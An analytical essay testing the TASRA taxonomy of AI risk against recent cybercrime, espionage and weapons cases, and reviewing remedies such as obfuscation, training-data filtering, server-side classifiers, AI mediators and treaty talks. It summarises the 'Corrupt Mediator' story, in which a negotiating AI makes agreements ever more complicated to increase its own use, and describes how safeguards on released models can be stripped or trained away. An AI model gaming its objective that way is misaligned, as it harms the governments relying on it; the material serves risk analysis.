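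Governments and their supporters may also use a company's AI against the company's wishes. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that people tried to use Claude for state surveillance and weapons software, in a set of misuse cases with ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The wide reading is clearly better for cases like these, because a policymaker needs to know about the people who chose the target.

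### How much of the harm is due to AI

TASRA's tree starts from a harm that AI "precipitates", and the Binance theft may not meet even that condition. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports a security expert's view that the exchange's AI tools became part of the hack, but other steps were ordinary deception. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the hackers got into two engineers' computers with a bogus job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money. The hackers may also have used AI themselves. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean groups use AI to research targets and deceive people. This belief concerns the groups'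 general methods and doesn't establish what happened at Binance.

The laundering probably wasn't done by AI, although it looked that way. Greig reports that the stolen money moved through about 40,000 transactions, reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the blockchain security firm Elliptic, thought this was ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent.

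It is unclear whether the theft needed AI. Critch and Russell don't say how much AI must contribute to a harm for the decision tree to cover it. Zhang and others try to measure that contribution, or marginal risk. This omission matters little in a case like the flash crash, where algorithms did the trading, but it matters more in most cybercrime, where AI speeds up work that criminals were already doing.

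### Whether the harms are large enough

Critch and Russell give no threshold for harm on a societal scale. One of their examples, taken from a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is large-scale harm to the financial system. The Binance theft falls short of that standard, although AsiaOne says it could be the largest financial theft ever. Binance closed for several days, replaced the stolen coins from its reserves and reopened. Investigators and companies froze about $3 billion of the stolen funds, and Binance's founder credited US agencies with preventing a significant fall in the price of Bitcoin.

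The answer may differ for the thefts as a whole. Suspected North Korean hackers have taken more than $13 billion since 2021, and the average loss per attack has risen from $50 million to $185 million, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis cited by Greig. Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US agencies have repeatedly warned that this money is a major source of funds for the country's weapons programs. A nuclear arsenal is a societal-scale danger, but AI is a small part of the long causal chain leading to it.

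The ShinyHunters cases are better candidates, because widespread harm to individuals also counts and these cases involved the records of tens of millions of airline passengers. However, access to a person's record does not in itself harm that person, and Anthropic doesn't report how many passengers suffered any loss.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had a working exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and that it believed AI had helped develop the exploit. It was the first such case the group knew of. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, and Google thinks its discovery may have stopped them. This is about as close to the WannaLaugh story as any publicly known case, and it fits Type 5 well on the wide reading.

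Small cases can also add up. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Suppose thousands of unconnected criminals each use AI to do modest damage, and together they make online life unsafe. On the wide reading of "creators", these criminals are all creators, and they have no common plan. The first question therefore puts the case in Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, rather than criminal weaponization, even though each of them means harm.

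### Where the line between criminal and state gives way

If the FBI is right that the hackers worked for the North Korean government, the Binance theft is state weaponization on the wide reading. But the tree describes Type 6 as AI that states deploy in war, civil war or law enforcement, and a state that robs an exchange for money is doing none of these.

Profit also complicates the classification, because Type 4 covers creators who cause harm as a side effect of seeking profit. A thief also wants money and may bear the victim no ill will. The best distinction is probably that a thief's gain is the victim's loss, whereas a company can profit from a polluting product even if nobody breathes the fumes. By that test, theft and extortion count as intended harm. Espionage is harder to place, although spies who steal drone designs from a country their government is fighting presumably mean to hurt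 that country.

Private criminals also took part in the Binance case. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers bear the risk that somebody freezes the money. If that happened here, a state operation became a criminal business within days or even hours, and anyone trying to recover the coins had to deal with both.

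Other cases leave the fifth question unanswered. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha, that targeted about fifty organizations and included two computer science undergraduates. The group collected material that matched the interests of state intelligence. One student had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. But the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which is unexpected for a foreign intelligence operation, and Anthropic doesn't say that any government directed it. The students might have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or practicing.

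The attacks by a lone French-speaking activist on European political parties, media and think tanks are easier to classify. They are Type 5, criminal weaponization, even though the motive was political. The activist stole about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. A few years ago, attacks on this scale might have made investigators suspect a government.

Anthropic says the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, and CyberScoop summarizes Anthropic's report as finding that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. Investigators have other evidence, such as the choice of targets, which helped to identify the Russian operation, and the FBI named North Korea about two days after the Binance theft. But victims have to respond before they know whether an attack is Type 5 or Type 6, and in the first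 hours they need much the same defenses for both.

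## Whether the proposed remedies work

Critch and Russell propose program obfuscation against criminals. They also propose AI mediators and shared control of powerful systems against capable states, which they admit may be a long shot. These are all research directions rather than finished defenses, so whether they work depends on whether the research has produced anything since 2023 and whether any results would stop these harms.

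### The picture describer

The obfuscation example is the picture-describing tool whose makers don't want the public to use it on individuals. Call the tool D. The makers train a simpler program A, which returns "true" if a picture is acceptable and "false" if it contains, say, a person. They then combine the two:

1. Run A on the picture.
2. If A returns "true", run D and return the description.
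3. If A returns "false", return "unacceptable scene".

Someone who downloads the combined program could remove A and run D alone. The makers therefore obfuscate the program before releasing it, so that nobody can separate the two.

Software companies have long used improvised obfuscation methods, which attackers have tended to break, so Critch and Russell want methods backed by mathematical proofs. Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing that a user couldn't learn by running it, which cryptographers call virtual black-box obfuscation. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) recounts that the researchers who formalized this idea also proved it impossible in general. They proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which is the kind Critch and Russell recommend.

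The weaker guarantee is about pairs of programs. Suppose C₀ and C₁ are the same size and give the same output for every input. After obfuscation, no efficient test can tell which of them it is looking at. In the notation of *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026), slightly simplified, every efficient test T must satisfy

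|Pr[T(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[T(O(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here O is the obfuscator, λ is a number that sets the security level, and negl(λ) shrinks extremely fast as λ grows.

With unlimited time, an obfuscator can achieve this simply by searching for the smallest program that does the same job, taking the first in alphabetical order if there are several. C₀ and C₁ both lead to the same smallest program, so no one can tell from the result which one the search started from. The search would take impossibly long for any useful program, and the hard part is getting the same guarantee efficiently.

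Critch and Russell don't explain how this guarantee protects D, and the connection isn't obvious. Suppose another describer, E, matches D on acceptable pictures but can't describe people. A never lets a picture of a person through, so D and E behave identically behind it. If A combined with D is the same size as A combined with E, nobody can tell the obfuscated versions apart. But an attacker who could extract a working describer of people from the version with D could tell them apart, since the version with E doesn't contain one. So D is safe as long as such an E could exist, even if nobody builds it.

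D's answers are still visible, so somebody could train a new describer on them, and it might work on pictures of people as well.

Obfuscation also requires a program that can recognize misuse from its input. A program can check a picture for people, but one that flies parcels to an address has no obvious way to detect a bomb in one of them. Obfuscation therefore does little to prevent misuse of TASRA's delivery drone. It suits the therapy program better, because the attacker has to get inside that program and change its goal.

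### The two open questions about obfuscation

Critch and Russell ask whether indistinguishability obfuscation can be based on more secure assumptions. Proofs in this field show only that breaking the obfuscation would require solving some problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Basing the proof on a better-tested problem would give more confidence that future AI systems won't break the obfuscation.

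Cryptographers had largely answered this question almost three years before TASRA appeared, though TASRA doesn't cite their result. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) showed how to obfuscate any program of reasonable size, given four assumptions that they considered well founded. Two are about the difficulty of solving linear equations with random errors, one is about a type of algebraic group used in cryptography, and one is about generating random-looking bits by very simple means.

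The answer is incomplete because a large quantum computer could break the assumption about groups. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* lists several candidate schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. One of them, from 2025, relies partly on a new problem that has had less testing.

Critch and Russell also ask whether obfuscation can become efficient enough for AI programs such as neural networks. They considered the methods of 2023 too inefficient to be practical. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that in one early line of work, the size of the obfuscated program grew roughly as s^10.92, where s is the size of the original. Researchers later reduced this to s^5. Even at s^5, a program with a thousand elementary steps could grow to about a quadrillion steps.

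A 2025 scheme called Diamond iO replaces a computationally demanding step, in which encryption is applied repeatedly, with simpler matrix operations. Part of its overhead grows in proportion to the length of the input, which for a photograph can be millions of bits. The total size is still only known to be polynomial in the program's size, s, so it could, for example, grow as s^5. None of these results is specifically about neural networks, so the question Critch and Russell asked remains open despite real progress on the general problem.

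### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A simpler approach, which Critch and Russell call naive, is to train the picture-describing model only on acceptable pictures and hope that it describes unacceptable ones badly. The model might generalize to them anyway, and if training is expensive, its developers can't easily start again.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on language models. They wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but were otherwise normal. Their filter first checked each document for suspicious terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. The researchers could then use a small AI classifier to review the rest, or discard them all. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

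The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). They used filtered data for all but one of the models, which was trained on the unfiltered data. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on these questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

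The more important test was whether further training could restore the knowledge, since anyone who downloads a model can train it. Earlier safeguards that developers added after the main training usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times better than the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues compared them with. However, filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it later.

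This makes "naive" look too harsh, at least for knowledge that consists mainly of specialized facts. A model can't easily work out the results of a virology experiment from cookery books and court records. But describing a person in a photograph draws on skills a model also learns from pictures of dogs, clothes and furniture, so Critch and Russell's doubt may well be right for their own example. The models in the experiment were small and deliberately undertrained by commercial standards, and a much stronger model might infer more of what is missing.

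Their point about cost still holds. Filtering the data before training is cheap, but a developer who discovers a dangerous ability afterward may have to retrain the whole model.

### Keeping the model on the company's servers

Most leading companies have avoided the problem of releasing a program safely by keeping the model on their own servers. As O'Brien and colleagues note, this lets them monitor and filter inputs and outputs. The design closely resembles TASRA's combined program, with classifiers in the role of A, but users can't remove the classifiers because they never receive the code. Companies have relied on such protections as models have become more capable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain weapons of mass destruction.

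A server has practical advantages over obfuscation. It runs at full speed, and the company can improve the classifiers after a failure or ban a user, as Anthropic did in the cases described earlier. A developer relying on obfuscation would have to get A right before release, since nobody can recall the copies.

But keeping a model on a server protects it only while the company controls it. If thieves copy the model, they can run it without the classifiers, so working obfuscation would still be valuable. Server safeguards also don't apply to models that developers release openly, which O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 to be six to twelve months behind closed models. Unless that lag grows, safeguards that exist only on servers will delay misuse by months, and filtering the training data of open models becomes more important.

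Governments are a further problem because they can pressure the company that owns the servers. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes a dispute in which Anthropic wanted contractual limits on the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy on human control. The dispute also shows the weakness of TASRA's suggestion that computer scientists refuse to help build autonomous weapons, since a government with a large budget can usually find another company if one refuses.

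### Alice, Bob and Medi

TASRA's first proposal for capable states is a mediator. Critch and Russell suggest studying it through an online game for two people, Alice and Bob, and an AI assistant called Medi. Bob has the screen and controller of a video game, but only Alice, on the other side of the world, knows its goal. She can write Bob a message, which loses points, or choose one of Medi's suggestions without losing any.

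The team's score is Bob's score in the video game minus a penalty for each message Alice writes. If Bob earns 10 points and Alice writes two messages with a 2-point penalty each, the team gets 6. If Medi had suggested two equally good messages instead, the team would have got 10. Alice's messages will be much better than Medi's at first, and the research question is whether Medi can learn to suggest useful ones after practice with many people and games.

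In this version Alice and Bob want the same thing, so the game tests communication, not conflict. Critch and Russell therefore propose a symmetrical version in which each has a goal and can affect the other's. Medi suggests messages to both and can send them a joint proposal that becomes a contract if both accept. This is closer to a peace negotiation, but it leaves out the threat of invasion.

Some evidence suggests that AI can mediate between people who disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to read a small group's opinions on a political issue and write a statement the group could endorse. In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. But the participants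 were members of the British public discussing policy, with no territory to lose and no reason to fear that the others would cheat.

TASRA itself contains a warning about mediators in "The Corrupt Mediator", one of its stories about well-meant AI. Governments use a company's software to negotiate laws and treaties. The software learns to increase its own use, so it settles small disputes while making the agreements ever more complicated. The governments come to depend on it, trade declines and wars gradually become more frequent. A mediator trained to get the parties to sign, or to use it again, could do harm without anyone intending it.

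### Sharing control of an AI

Critch and Russell's other proposal is for rival states to share control of a powerful AI instead of each racing to build one. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that the obvious design, an AI that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of its owners' interests, can serve those owners poorly if they disagree about what will happen.

They looked for policies that are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for the other. Each owner judges the policies by its own beliefs. Under every such policy, the AI multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner had given to what the AI has since observed. With two owners, and with the weights rescaled to add up to one, this gives

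Alice's new weight = (Alice's weight × Alice's probability) ÷ (Alice's weight × Alice's probability + Bob's weight × Bob's probability)

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5, and something happens to which Alice had given a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. If a second event follows with the same two probabilities, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and Bob's falls to 0.1. The theorem leaves out the rescaling, but this doesn't change what the AI does, because only the ratio of the weights matters.

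The paper's example of a cake shows the reason for the rule. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. A robot with fixed equal weights would split it, which gives each of them 20. But both would prefer what is in effect a bet, in which the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

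Alice and Bob can't both be right about the bet. Their expectations add up to 54, but the winner gets 30 and the loser gets nothing, while an even split would have been worth 40 in total. So the rule may seem unfair to Bob. He may have been unlucky rather than foolish, since events with a probability of 0.3 do happen, yet he loses influence over everything the AI does afterwards, including decisions unrelated to the event. But Bob agreed to the rule and thought it was a good deal at the time.

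*TASRA* describes a trade-off for the mediator, Medi. If Medi proposes a deal that looks good to both Alice and Bob, it may do so despite predicting that the deal will turn out badly for Bob. If it proposes only deals that treat both equitably over time, Bob may find none of them attractive and leave the negotiation. The trade-off disappears only if Alice and Bob come to hold the same beliefs.

For states, enforcement is probably a bigger obstacle than fairness. The 2017 paper acknowledges that the owners must be willing to uphold the contract after the bets have been settled. A country whose weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 has a strong reason to leave, and may have the military force to do so. Critch and Russell describe an agreement that would attract all parties, but they don't show how to make a state keep it. Their theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs, while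 real governments often hide or misstate theirs. They leave to future work how owners would bargain under such conditions and what happens when owners can still act for themselves.

### The treaty route

Russell has put more public effort into a treaty on autonomous weapons than into mediators. Countries have discussed such a treaty mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 member countries. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

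In September 2026, a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons finished three years of work with a report that all its members accepted. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. By then 76 states wanted to move on to negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership.

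The members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, writes that at about two in the morning on the last night, a draft still included the word "negotiate" and references to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the references were gone.

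The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, which may or may not be binding, and the experts will report back in 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could also be viewed less favorably. The agreement allows the talks to continue but isn't a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

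The objecting states have reasons beyond wanting the weapons. The United States argues that the laws of war already require human judgment in telling soldiers from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military gain, and taking precautions. It also thinks no single standard of control can suit every weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input than one that searches for targets in a city, and a strict rule could slow American forces against enemies who ignore it.

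Russia agrees that existing law is enough, but thinks each state should decide how humans control the weapons. It also claims that autonomous weapons could spare civilians because machines are precise and don't suffer from fatigue or stress (Lieber Institute, *No New Rules Needed*, 2026). According to diplomats cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

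Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, however good the technology becomes, and that a machine, unlike a commander, can't answer for breaking the law. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, fears that autonomous weapons will spread to criminals because they are far easier to get than nuclear weapons. If she is right, a treaty among states is also a remedy for Type 5, criminal weaponization.

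Evidence from recent wars weakens the objecting states' case, but not all of it supports the campaigners. In Gaza, Israeli operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target suggested by an AI system, so the judgment that the American position relies on can become a formality. In Ukraine, Russian short-range drones killed 577 civilians in 2025, which makes Moscow's promises about sparing civilians hard to believe. But people steered many of those drones and chose to hit civilians, so a rule requiring human control would not have stopped them.

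Mediation probably wouldn't have saved the Geneva talks either. It helps people who want an agreement but can't find the terms, and Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Bets might help a little more. Russia's claim about civilians is a prediction, so states that disagree about it could in principle sign rules that tighten if civilian deaths rise, though a government that doubts its own prediction would refuse.

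Many campaigners have given up on the convention, and Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue elsewhere. Willing states could then write a treaty that Russia and the United States could not veto, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Neither country joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still discourage companies from making them and help keep them from criminals, but it would not bind the states most able to build them in large numbers.
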